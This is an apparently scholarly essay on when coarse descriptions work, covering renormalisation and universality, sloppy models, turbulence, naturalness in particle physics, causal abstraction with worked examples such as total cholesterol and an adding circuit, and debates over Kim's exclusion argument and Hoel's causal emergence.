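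Alexander Reutlinger and Marc Lange think this explanation is more ordinary than Batterman makes it sound. On their view, it explains the shared behaviour by citing features the systems have in common, namely their dimension and symmetry. Batterman replies that someone still has to explain why those features matter and others don't. He seems right, but Reutlinger and Lange can accept his point. The common features explain why two fluids behave alike, and the renormalisation group explains why those features matter.

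Alexander Franklin objects that Kadanoff's method of grouping spins doesn't adequately explain universality, but that a more abstract method starting from a smooth field does. Batterman answers that starting from a smooth field assumes much of what needs explaining, because the field already has a chosen dimension and symmetry and omits the molecules.

Butterfield treats universality as a form of multiple realisability and sees no threat to reduction in it. The renormalisation group lets physicists deduce a large-scale theory from a small-scale one for a whole family of theories at once. Physicists averaged over fine detail long before they had this method. The older mean-field theory predicted the same β for different fluids, though it gave 0.5 instead of about 0.35.

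The most technical disagreement is over whether physicists need to treat systems as infinite. At a critical point, spins influence one another over an infinite distance, which is possible only in an infinite system. Batterman holds that physicists need this idealisation to find the fixed points, although the results apply to real, finite magnets and fluids. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) disputes that finding the fixed points requires the mathematics of infinite systems. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) suggests that infinities may be essential to the theory of critical points but not to explaining universality, which symmetry might explain in another way.

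The Ising chain partly supports the critics. Its fixed points are the solutions of x = x², where x is tanh K, and the rule behind that equation comes from summing over one spin at a time. A chain of 1,024 spins that starts at K = 1 still has 64 spins when K has fallen to 0.013, so it gets very close to the fixed point at K = 0 without being infinite. But Batterman's claim is about critical points, and the chain has none above absolute zero.

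*Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* raises the more practical possibility that the renormalisation group is a method for finding variables that make the remaining detail conditionally irrelevant. The definition of conditional irrelevance doesn't provide a way to find such variables, and it is unclear how many fields outside physics have a comparable method.

### Models that depend on a few combinations of parameters

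Many models outside physics also work despite great uncertainty about their details. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) looked for a common reason by measuring how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. In many models, the predictions depend strongly on a few "stiff" combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest, which they call "sloppy".

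Their simplest case is a particle that hops along a line. At each step it stays put or moves up to three places either way, and seven parameters set the probabilities. An observer watching many such particles can measure all seven parameters equally well after one step, but after many steps only a few combinations of them are easy to measure. These combinations give the rate at which particles appear or disappear, their average drift, and how fast they spread out.

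For example, under one hopping rule, a particle moves by −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3 places with equal probability. Under another, it moves by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 places with equal probability. Both rules have an average move of zero and a variance of 4. After one step, the rules are easy to tell apart because only the first can move a particle by two places. After 100 steps, a particle has about a 2% chance of being back where it started under either rule, and the two chances differ by less than one part in 2,000.

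Machta and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-dimensional Ising model with 13 parameters at its critical point. As they observed fewer spins, the parameter combinations for temperature and external field stayed easy to measure, while the others became harder to measure. This matches the renormalisation group's division into relevant and irrelevant parameters. They compared these results with earlier ones for a model of signalling proteins, an artificial neural network and radioactive decay, which had similar hierarchies of parameter importance. The least important combinations they plotted would take about ten billion times as much data to measure as the most important ones.

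The physics models became sloppy only when the observations were coarse. Machta and colleagues add that a biologist who measures each parameter in a separate experiment shouldn't expect a hierarchy. Sloppiness therefore depends on what someone observes as well as on the system. Many biological models also lack a clear gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations, so their similarity to the physics models doesn't show how to simplify them.

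A good fit is also weak evidence for the details of a sloppy model. A model of a cell, for example, may fit the data with a wide range of reaction rates.

*Invariance before structure* (2026) extends the idea to machine learning. It distinguishes compressing a system's states, as when a gas is described by its temperature and pressure, from compressing its parameters, as in sloppy models. Compressing the parameters doesn't always compress the states, since a model might depend on only three combinations of parameters and still need thousands of variables to describe its current state. The paper links parameter compression to the finding that neural networks with different designs and starting values can learn similar internal representations. This similarity would make sense if most combinations of parameters mattered little, though training the networks on similar data could also produce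 it.

### Turbulence

Turbulent flow is hard to simplify because it has no gap between large and small scales. Big eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until viscosity smooths out the smallest. The ratio between the largest and smallest eddies grows roughly as the ¾ power of the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. At a Reynolds number of a million, if the largest eddies are a metre across, the smallest are about 0.03 mm, with every size in between. Simulating them all would require around 30 trillion grid points.

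In water, even the smallest eddies are about 100,000 times larger than the spacing between molecules, so engineers can still use the Navier–Stokes equation and leave the molecules out. They can't leave out the small eddies in the same way, because no similar gap in size separates them from the large ones.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the equation contains products of velocities. If the water at some point moves at 1 m/s half the time and 3 m/s the other half, its average speed is 2 m/s, but the average of its squared speed is 5, not 4, the square of 2. An equation for the average flow therefore contains averages of products, equations for those contain averages of triple products, and so on without end. Engineers stop the sequence with approximate formulas, which they adjust to fit experiments. These formulas can work well for flows like those tested, but they lack the kind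 of error estimate that the point-mass model has.

A system can sometimes be simplified even when no gap separates its large scales from its small ones. Near a critical point, a fluid contains droplets of liquid and vapour nested inside one another, at all scales from the molecular to the visible. The renormalisation group works there because the pattern looks the same at each scale. In 1941 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed something similar for mid-sized eddies in turbulence. In his theory, the typical squared difference in velocity between two points a distance ℓ apart grows as ℓ to the power ⅔. Measurements come close to this, but rare, violent fluctuations depart from the theory's simple scaling.

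Renormalisation-group ideas have been more clearly successful with the onset of turbulence. *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) reports that very simple models accurately describe how certain shear flows, in which neighbouring layers move at different speeds, change from smooth to turbulent. These models leave out most of the fluid's behaviour, but they belong to the same universality class as the transition.

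### The Higgs mass and the cosmological constant

Two measured constants may be exceptions to the rule that small-scale physics hardly matters at large scales. One is the mass of the Higgs boson, about 125 GeV. In a standard calculation, any much heavier particle that interacts with the Higgs shifts the square of the Higgs mass by an amount that grows with the square of the heavier particle's mass. If such particles have masses of 10¹⁶ GeV, as some theories propose, their contributions and the Higgs's original mass term would have to cancel to more than 25 digits to leave 125 GeV.

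The electron doesn't have this problem. If the electron's mass were zero, the theory would have an extra symmetry, so corrections to the mass are proportional to the mass itself and stay small. No known symmetry limits corrections to the Higgs mass in this way.

In *Two Notions of Naturalness*, Williams (2018) argues that physicists had good reason to be troubled. They expect low-energy physics not to depend sensitively on the details of physics at much higher energies, and similar reasoning had led, or could have led, to successful predictions, including the mass of the charm quark. Many expected the Large Hadron Collider to find new particles that would remove the sensitivity, but its first two runs found none.

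Manohar thinks there is no problem to solve. The huge contributions appear because physicists calculate a low-energy quantity from high-energy parameters that nobody has measured. If they start from the measured Higgs mass instead, heavy particles have only small or slowly varying effects. *Renormalization, Decoupling and the Hierarchy Problem* (Choi, 2024) supports this with explicit calculations. When the Higgs mass is defined by measurement at one momentum and the interaction strengths are held fixed, a heavy particle of mass M changes the Higgs mass at other momenta by an amount that falls as 1/M². Choi doesn't try to explain why the measured mass is so small.

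The two sides are partly answering different questions. Manohar and Choi give good reasons to think that physicists can use the Higgs mass without knowing about heavier particles, much as an engineer can use the viscosity of water without knowing about molecules. Williams asks what happens when someone tries to derive the Higgs mass from a deeper theory. Slightly different molecules would give water a slightly different viscosity, but a change in the twentieth digit of a high-energy parameter could completely change the Higgs mass. The effective theory can still make predictions despite this sensitivity, though it would be surprising for one of its constants to depend so delicately on the deeper theory.

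The other constant is the cosmological constant, which describes the energy of empty space and its effect on the expansion of the universe. When estimates include quantum effects up to the highest energies at which current theories could apply, they exceed the observed value by about 120 orders of magnitude. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) lists it with the Higgs mass as the two major exceptions to naturalness. Koberinski takes the failure to fix either one as a sign that physicists should look beyond effective field theory.

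Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, accepts decoupling as a meaningful expectation for the Higgs but denies that it is one for the cosmological constant. The decoupling theorem applies to particles in a fixed spacetime, where only differences in energy have observable effects. The total energy of empty space matters only through gravity, and physicists have no reliable theory of gravity at very high energies from which to remove the fine detail. Koberinski and Smeenk, in *Λ and the limits of effective field theory*, go further and take the enormous mismatch as a reason to reject the assumption that general relativity can always be treated as an effective theory. If they are right, the cosmological constant never met the conditions for expecting decoupling, so the mismatch does not show decoupling failing where it should have worked.

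## When a coarse causal model is true to the fine one

Physicists can often use a fine theory to derive which coarse variables will work. In medicine and ecology, researchers more often choose variables because they are easy to measure. Such a variable may predict an outcome well even when there is no definite answer to what would happen if someone changed it.

The best-known example is total cholesterol, the sum of harmful low-density cholesterol (LDL) and supposedly protective high-density cholesterol (HDL). In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) use it to show that an instruction like "raise total cholesterol" can describe several experiments with opposite results.

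### One instruction, two experiments

Their figures are invented. Suppose that 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

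In a survey, 61% of people with medium total cholesterol would have heart disease, compared with 40% of those with low total cholesterol. Another survey of the same population would find the same link. But a doctor can't use this link to predict what will happen if a treatment brings patients' totals to medium. If the treatment leaves them with high HDL and low LDL, 10% will get heart disease, compared with 80% if it leaves them with low HDL and high LDL.

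A randomised trial doesn't remove the ambiguity. A trial of one drug might give 10% and a trial of another 80%, and researchers couldn't tell from either result that it depended on how the drug changed the total. If nobody knows more than the total, Spirtes and Scheines think the most informative answer gives both figures.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, report that real diet experiments led to opposite conclusions about total cholesterol, and they explain the conflict in this way. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) more cautiously calls this a partial explanation. HDL's protective effect is now in doubt, because drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart disease. But the ambiguity remains as long as the two kinds of cholesterol have different effects, even if those effects aren't opposite.

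Changing the equation that predicts heart disease from total cholesterol wouldn't help. In a version of the example in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), the same person gets heart disease with high LDL alone but not with high HDL alone. Total cholesterol is the same in both cases, so no function of it can predict both outcomes correctly. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that reversing the arrow, so that heart disease affects cholesterol, also fails, and that perhaps no causal diagram of these two variables is adequate.

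Total cholesterol is still useful to doctors. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that LDL is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from total cholesterol, HDL and triglycerides (another blood fat). A variable can therefore be useful for measurement even if it is a poor choice of cause.

Spirtes and Scheines also give a case in which total cholesterol is a legitimate cause of heart disease. Suppose the risk of heart disease is 10% when the total is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high, whatever the mix of HDL and LDL. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease. But suppose HDL also causes a second disease, which affects 20% of people with low HDL and 90% of people with high HDL. Setting the total to medium has no definite effect on that disease, because a medium total can include either low or high HDL, so total cholesterol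 is not a legitimate cause of it.

### Matching interventions

A *structural causal model* consists of variables and an equation for each one, which gives its value in terms of its causes. Some causes lie outside the model and have no equations. To represent an intervention, a modeller replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Rubenstein and colleagues use the example of a room with two bulbs and a window:

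light = 1 if bulb 1 = 1 or bulb 2 = 1 or daylight = 1, and light = 0 otherwise.

Taking out the first bulb replaces its equation with "bulb 1 = 0".

A coarser model might keep only the number of bulbs that are on. Setting the number to 1 doesn't determine which bulb is on, but the room is lit either way, so the coarse model gives the right answer. The number wouldn't be enough to work out which side of the room was brighter.

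*Causal abstraction* is a general version of this comparison. It relates a fine causal model to a coarse one through a map of variables, which assigns fine variables to each coarse one, and a map of values, which turns their values into a coarse value. A modeller can then reach a coarse result by two routes:

1. Carry out an intervention in the fine model and convert the result to coarse values.
2. Convert the intervention to its coarse counterpart and carry that out in the coarse model.

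Let τ (tau) be the coarse-graining map, and let ω (omega) be the rule that matches interventions. The coarse model is a causal abstraction of the fine one if

τ(result of i in the fine model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model

for every intervention i that the modeller allows. A closed description with its own rule passes a similar test for the passage of time, but closure doesn't require anyone to intervene. Total cholesterol fails the causal test because two fine interventions with the same coarse counterpart have different results.

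Rubenstein and colleagues defined a version of this relation, called an exact transformation, that compares the probabilities of the results. They also require interventions to combine in the same way at both levels, so if someone can carry out one fine intervention on top of another, they must be able to do the same with the coarse counterparts.

They proved that averages can pass this test exactly. Suppose a unit of cause 1 adds 1 to effect A and 2 to effect B, while a unit of cause 2 adds 3 to A and nothing to B. Raising the sum of the causes by one then raises the sum of the effects by three, whichever cause went up. The room averages in Simon's building are exact for a similar reason. But the result holds only for interventions that set both causes at once. Fixing cause 1 alone leaves the average free to vary, so that intervention has no counterpart in the coarse model. Whether a coarse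 model is exact therefore depends on which interventions the modeller allows.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) argues that exact transformations are too permissive, partly because well-chosen probabilities can hide a difference between two models. For example, suppose y copies x when a coin lands tails and takes the opposite value when it lands heads. If the coin is fair, y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x is. A model in which x has no effect on y then gives the same probabilities under every intervention, although x makes a difference to y on every toss. With a biased coin, the two models give different probabilities. The paper's stricter definition avoids this by requiring that, for every setting of the outside causes, intervening on the fine model and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining first and then making the corresponding intervention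 on the coarse model.

They also object that Rubenstein and colleagues let the modeller choose ω separately, which can hide differences too. In the stricter definition, the map of values determines which interventions match. In one of their examples, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and a campaign can run two advertisements. The coarse model keeps each group's total vote and which side won. Running an advertisement has an obvious coarse counterpart, but forcing one person to vote yes has none, because it doesn't fix the group's total.

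Beckers and Halpern expect the most useful kind of abstraction to be *constructive abstraction*, in which each coarse variable has its own separate set of fine variables. The modeller may leave out some fine variables.

### Approximate abstraction

Exact matches are rare outside mathematics. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) therefore allow the two routes to give different results and measure the difference. Their example is El Niño, a recurring warming of the equatorial Pacific. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues had sorted detailed maps of wind and sea temperature into a few coarse states. They wanted all the wind patterns in a coarse state to have the same effect on the coarse temperature state. One of the temperature states corresponded to El Niño, but the coarse model's predictions were only approximately right.

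Some coarse interventions may have no meaning even in a good model. Beckers and colleagues give the example of changing the temperature of a gas while holding its pressure and volume constant. This is impossible under the gas law for a fixed amount of gas, so the modeller has to exclude the intervention.

There are also different ways to combine the gaps into one error. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, use the largest gap for any choice of coarse variables, which suits someone who needs a guarantee. An average is easier to estimate from a sample, but a serious error in a rare case barely changes it. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that researchers still disagree about which of several related definitions suits which situation.

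Schooltink and Zennaro also let a fine model cover only part of a coarse one. An ecologist could then combine a study of hunting that counts all deer as one group with a study of wolves that counts red deer and fallow deer separately. Merging the two species is harmless only if the outcomes of interest depend on the total number of deer and not on the proportion of each species.

### A wrong explanation of an adding circuit

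A wrong explanation of even a small logic circuit can predict every output correctly. The example below simplifies a circuit from *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026).

The circuit adds two numbers, A and B, each from 0 to 3. Each number uses two wires, one for twos and one for ones, so 3 is "11" and 1 is "01". If both ones wires are on, the circuit turns on a carry wire, which passes an extra two to the next stage. The coarse model treats A, B, the carry K and the result R as numbers. If T is how many twos wires are on, its equations are:

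- K = 1 if A and B are both odd, and 0 otherwise.
- R = 2(T + K), plus 1 if exactly one of A and B is odd.

For 3 + 1, T is 1 and K is 1, so R is 4. If someone holds the carry wire at 0, the circuit's twos stage receives only the two from A, so the output is 2. Setting K to 0 in the coarse model gives the same result, R = 2(1 + 0) = 2.

A wrong explanation could reverse the carry, setting K to 0 when both numbers are odd and 1 otherwise, and then correct for this by replacing K with 1 − K in the equation for R. It gives the right result for all 16 pairs of inputs. But if someone holds the carry wire at 0 during 3 + 1, the explanation predicts 2(1 + 1) = 4, while the circuit gives 2.

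Someone could also catch this error by reading the carry wire. Other errors don't show up even when someone reads every variable. In another of Méloux and colleagues' examples, x affects m and y separately, with m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2. The wrong explanation is that x affects y through m, with y = 1.5m + 0.5. The correct and wrong explanations give the same y for every value of x. If x is 1, for example, m is 3 and both give y = 5. But if someone sets m to 11 and leaves x at 1, y stays at 5, while the wrong explanation predicts 17.

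### Which tests catch a wrong explanation?

Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which measures of an explanation's validity can detect errors like these. They built ten simulated systems whose coarse explanations are well established, and made broken versions of each.

| System | Fine model | Coarse explanation | One broken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Gas law | Wrong power of temperature |
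| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two populations | Prey breed 1.5 times too fast |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | No diffusion |
| Heat in two dimensions | Vibrating lattice | Heat equation | Diffusion ten times too fast |
| Magnet | Simulated atoms and spins | Ising model | Links twice as strong |
| Small neural network | Numbers inside the network | Program that ranks items | Ranks reversed |
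| Gene network | Gene activity in six cells | One cell's signal switches on a gene in its neighbours | Wrong cells treated as neighbours |
| Adding circuit | Individual wires | Arithmetic on whole numbers | One type of logic gate replaced by another |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates | Wrong gate for the sum |
| 6502 processor | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions | One bit stuck at 0 |

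Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures of how well a coarse model explains a fine one. Some check whether the coarse model gives the same outputs as the fine one, or whether its outputs respond to inputs in the same way. Others check whether the fine system contains the information that the explanation refers to, or whether interventions have matching effects. The researchers wanted correct explanations to have an error of at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and broken ones to have an error of at least 0.15. Measures based on causal abstraction separated the two groups best and were usable on every system. Several other measures gave high errors even to correct explanations.

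Their own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, averages the gap between the two routes over randomly chosen interventions. It also includes interventions on the variables that the explanation leaves out as irrelevant. The explanation implies that these interventions will change nothing, so any change counts as an error.

They then tried the measures on six explanations with deliberate mistakes that are harder to detect. The last column shows whether the causal abstraction error still revealed the mistake when it was computed without disturbing the left-out variables.

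| What happens in the system | Broken explanation | Caught without disturbing left-out variables? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden resource affects the final number of prey | Only the starting populations matter | No |
| y is 1 if m is 1, or if exactly one of a and b is 1 | y equals m, and a and b are irrelevant | No |
| m = 2x and z = m + 3 | m = 3x and z = 2m/3 + 3 | Yes |
| x affects m and y separately | x affects y through m | Yes |
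| y is 1 if m is at least 2, and m is only ever 0 or 2 | y is 1 if m is at least 1 | Yes |
| x affects y through m | x affects m and y separately | Yes |

Only the full causal abstraction error detected all six. A related measure from neural network research, which swaps internal states between two runs, detected only the fourth and fifth.

The second row shows how easy it is to miss an omitted variable. As long as a and b are both 0, y equals m and the explanation looks perfect. Setting a alone to 1 turns y on even when m is 0. Setting both a and b to 1 leaves y unchanged, so the test has to change the two variables independently.

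How much this test matters depends on how someone will use the explanation. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that if nobody intervenes on a variable, a modeller can leave it out and treat its effects as noise, and the simpler model will still be exact. An explanation that ignores the hidden resource might therefore be good enough for an ecologist who is sure the resource will stay the same, but not for one who plans to change it.

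Méloux and colleagues designed the six cases to expose errors that other measures would miss, which makes the perfect score less impressive. At most two of the ten larger systems had any left-out variables to disturb, so most of the evidence for that step comes from two small artificial examples. The other measures' failures are more informative, because they show that an explanation can fit all the ordinary data and still be wrong about what an intervention would do.

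Disturbing more variables also has a drawback. In the fifth case, it sometimes pushed the system close to states it never normally reaches, which raised the error of the correct explanation. It then took more trials with the measure to distinguish the correct explanation from the broken one.

The gas simulation tested whether the error grows as a good explanation gradually fails. In a thin gas, the ideal gas law had an error of 0.023 when predicting pressure, and the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of molecules and their attraction, had an error of 0.014. As the gas became denser, the ideal law's error rose steadily, while the van der Waals equation stayed accurate for longer. Both failed almost completely above about nine times the starting density. This matches what physicists already knew about the two laws, which is good evidence that the measure tracks something real.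 The small difference between the laws' pressure errors in the thin gas means less, since each figure came from ten samples and the ideal law did slightly better at predicting volume and temperature.

### How many trials are enough

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to reliably tell correct explanations from broken ones. The gas needed more because its results varied more from run to run.

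The number of trials needed to expose a broken explanation depends on how often it goes wrong. If it is wrong on a fraction p of cases, the chance that none of n random trials shows the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bringing this chance below 5% takes about 3/p trials.

| Share of cases the explanation gets wrong | Chance that 30 trials expose it | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 29 |
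| 1 in 100 | 26% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | about 3,000 |

Méloux and colleagues tested this relationship on small neural networks that rank the items in a list. Their broken explanation was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, which happens in one out of ℓ lists of length ℓ. The number of trials needed to detect the error grew in proportion to ℓ, as they had calculated. They conclude that this number depends on how rare the error is, not on how complicated the network is. The networks also grew with the lists, so the experiment didn't fully separate rarity from complexity, but the close agreement with the calculation supports their conclusion.

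Thirty trials are enough to expose an explanation that is often wrong, but they can easily miss rare failures. Testing a suspected weakness directly can work much better than sampling at random. Méloux and colleagues suggest methods that choose each intervention based on earlier results, but they leave these to future work.

### Valid explanations that aren't good ones

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a low error doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Their measure takes the two models and the map between them as given, so a contrived map can achieve a low error if it is complicated enough. The same problem arises with trained neural networks. Keeping the sets of fine variables separate, disturbing left-out variables, and setting several variables at once all make it harder for such a map to pass, but they don't rule it out.

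A valid explanation can also be useless. If the coarse model is an exact copy of the fine one, it matches under every intervention with zero error but simplifies nothing. Causal abstraction can show that a unit is safe to use for certain interventions, but not that it is simple enough to be worth using or at the right level for the question.

All the coarse models in the study were also deterministic. An explanation that gives only probabilities is harder to check, because the tester must choose between comparing the overall probabilities and comparing the two models case by case, with the same chance events in both.

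### Finding coarse variables automatically

These tests can be run only after someone has proposed an explanation, and proposing one is difficult for a system that nobody understands. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, look for coarse variables using only data from the fine level. They assume that many fine variables have the same causes and effects, as genes or neurons with similar functions might.

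Suppose each of ten genes affects each of twenty others. A causal diagram needs 200 arrows to show this. If the ten genes act on the twenty only through some shared summary of their activity, a diagram with one coarse variable for that summary needs only 30 arrows, ten going into the variable and twenty coming out. Saulus and colleagues prove that coarse variables of this kind form a causal abstraction of the original system under one of Beckers and Halpern's definitions.

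Recovering the right coarse variables from data requires the further assumption that each coarse variable has at least one fine variable that affects it and no other coarse variable, and at least one fine variable that it alone affects. Researchers don't need to know in advance which fine variables these are. Under these conditions, the method has only one solution, apart from trivial changes such as relabelling the variables.

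Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulations with known answers and on a neural network that does arithmetic. Its assumptions are demanding and may be hard to check in a real cell or brain. But unlike constructive abstraction, the method allows a fine variable to belong to more than one coarse variable. A gene involved in two processes can contribute to the coarse variables for both, so the method could find useful coarse variables in a system that doesn't divide into separate parts.

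## Whether coarse units are real and do causal work

Even if a coarse model predicts the result of every intervention, its variables may not be causes. If particles and forces are enough to produce everything that happens, those variables might only summarise the causes.

### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave this doubt its best-known form, as a problem about the mind. Suppose a thirsty person raises a glass. The thirst depends on the state of the person's brain, and the physical processes there seem to be enough to move the arm. Kim's exclusion argument has three premises:

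1. If a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Thirst is not identical to the physical state that underlies it, since other physical states could also underlie thirst.
3. Events don't routinely have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets reach the heart at the same moment.

The brain's physical state is sufficient to move the arm, so the thirst seems to have no causal role. Philosophers call the first premise the causal closure of the physical. It is a claim about what causes physical events, whereas the closure of a summary is about what we can predict from the summary.

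The same reasoning seems to apply to cells, stars and markets, which also depend on physical states. Kim denied this, because a ten-kilogram table has causal powers that none of its atoms has. Ned Block's further worry was that if physics has no lowest level, causal powers would drain downwards forever.

Philosophers have disputed each premise. Some reject the second and identify thirst with the brain state, so there is only one cause. The drawback is that thirst in a human and thirst in an octopus may then be different properties, so a general law about thirst would not describe a single kind of thing.

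Others reject the third premise. Thirst doesn't accompany the brain state that guarantees it by coincidence, the way two bullets arrive together, so it isn't suspicious that both are sufficient for the same effect. This reply requires few concessions, but it doesn't explain what the thirst contributes.

Woodward and others instead treat causes as things that make a difference. Without the thirst, the person would have left the glass alone, whereas a slightly different brain state that still amounted to thirst would have had the same effect. The tests of causal abstraction require only this kind of difference-making. But anyone who thinks that a cause must produce its effect, as a push does, will say that this doesn't show that the thirst caused the action. Kim thought such accounts attributed causal power without justifying it.

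Yates once defended an account of this kind but, in *From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation* (2024), leans towards Kim's verdict on such accounts. Yates concentrates on the first premise, which has a loophole. A physical cause might be sufficient for an effect only because it first produces something non-physical, and the two then produce the effect together. Yates closes the loophole by supposing that basic physical properties, such as charge, supply all the powers needed for the effect.

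Yates argues that Kim's conclusion still depends on a further assumption, that supplying powers is the only causal work a property can do. Several forces acting on a particle combine into one net force. Yates argues that higher-level properties help determine how the forces combine, even though basic properties generate all of them. This would leave room for higher-level causes without adding any new force. It doesn't show that thirst is one of those causes, and Yates accepts that the solution probably wouldn't work if the deepest physics contained nothing like particles and forces.

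### Can a coarse level have more causal power?

In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) argues, contrary to Kim, that a coarse description can capture stronger causal relationships than the fine description it comes from. Hoel calls this *causal emergence*.

Hoel's measure is *effective information*. An experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the number of bits that the second state reveals about the first:

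effective information = H(next state) − H(next state, given the state set),

where H is uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three with equal probability. From the fourth, it always stays where it is. If an experimenter sets the system to each state equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so H(next state) is 2 bits. Three times out of four, the experimenter can't tell which of three states will follow, so the remaining uncertainty is ¾ log₂ 3, or 1.19 bits. The effective information is therefore 0.81 bits.

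The coarse description groups the first three states together. The experimenter sets the group and the fourth state equally often, and each always leads to itself. The effective information is 1 bit, so the coarse description scores higher even though it leaves out detail.

Hoel compares grouping to an error-correcting code. Sending a message of 12 binary digits through this system would take six steps using all four states, but random movement among the first three would garble much of the message. Using only the two groups would take 12 steps but cause no errors.

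### Where the extra information comes from

The two scores come from different experiments. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) gives the usual rule for intervening on groups, which is to set each group equally often and choose equally among the states inside it. In the example, this sets each of the first three states a sixth of the time and the fourth half the time. With those weights, the uncertainty about the next fine state is 1.79 bits, of which 0.79 remains once we know which state the experimenter set, so the fine description also scores 1 bit.

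This is true in general. Anyone who knows the fine states can work out the groups, so in any one set of experiments the groups can't carry more information than the states. The sender in Hoel's comparison could also avoid errors without grouping anything, by setting only the first and fourth states and checking whether the system was later in the fourth.

Hoel acknowledged that a coarse model can "warp" the mix of interventions. In information theory, a channel's capacity is the most information it can carry under any mix of inputs, and grouping the states moves the mix closer to the one that achieves this maximum. For these four states the capacity is exactly 1 bit. The calculation is correct, but it shows that equal weighting is a poor choice for the fine description, which is a weaker result than showing that the group has extra causal power.

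Equal weighting inside a group can also hide differences that matter. In the earlier chain, the system moves to c with probability 0.1 from a and 0.5 from b. Suppose that otherwise it is equally likely to be in a or b next, and that it never leaves c.

| Time between setting and recording | Effective information, three states (bits) | Effective information, a and b grouped (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.51 | 0.49 |
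| Two steps | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Over two steps, the grouping scores higher than the ungrouped description, even though a reaches c with probability 0.37 and b does so with probability 0.65. "Put the system in the group" is then as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol", and the theory removes the ambiguity only by averaging the two cases. Over one step the grouping scores lower, so whether the unit emerges also depends on how long the experimenter waits.

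### Hoel's replies and the revised theory

Hoel's early reply to the charge that experimenters impose the weights was that nature may also intervene on a system with statistical regularities. That is possible, but someone would have to show that a given system's surroundings do this. In a later reply, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) found similar gains with a dozen measures of causation, though the gains depend on the system and are often absent when the fine level has no uncertainty.

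Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, defends equal weighting at each level by pointing to ordinary practice. Someone testing a light switch compares "up" with "down" without weighting each position by how many arrangements of atoms it allows. This is a good reason to use equal weights when studying switches, but a weaker reason to compare the resulting score with one from a different experiment on the atoms.

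The revised theory no longer needs equal weights to find emergence. It combines how certainly a state determines what follows with how much different states differ in their effects. In the main version, the combined score equals the information in bits divided by log₂ n, the maximum for n states.

| Description | How often the experimenter sets each state | Information (bits) | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
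| Four states | ¼ each | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Four states | ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ and ½ | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two groups | ½ each | 1 | 1 |

The gain now survives matched weights, as Hoel says it can. But the two descriptions carry the same 1 bit, and the score rises only because the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1. Knowing the fine state is enough to predict the next group with certainty, but not which of the first three states comes next, and the coarse description omits that distinction. The revised score therefore increases when a description leaves out unpredictable detail. It is sensible to want a model to do this, but hard to see it as additional causal power.

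Hoel also no longer claims that the best coarse level replaces the fine one. He now credits each level with whatever it adds to the score of the levels below it. Coarse levels add nothing if every fine state leads with certainty to a next state that no other fine state leads to, because the fine level already has the highest possible score.

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the calculation to every possible grouping of a system's states. A system with only eight states has 4,140 groupings. In one five-state system, a starting state leads to a cycle of two states, which leads to two end states. Only five of the 52 groupings add anything, and the one that adds most separates the start, the cycle and the end. Most people would describe the system the same way, which is some evidence that the measure finds sensible units.

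Jansma and Hoel say that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply. This is true of criticisms of the old formula, but Jansma and Hoel still recommend equal weights at each level. They also dropped an earlier requirement that a grouping preserve the fine level's behaviour over time, so a grouping can score well for one step and still fail to predict what happens over several. They report that dropping the requirement made no significant difference, but they give no data.

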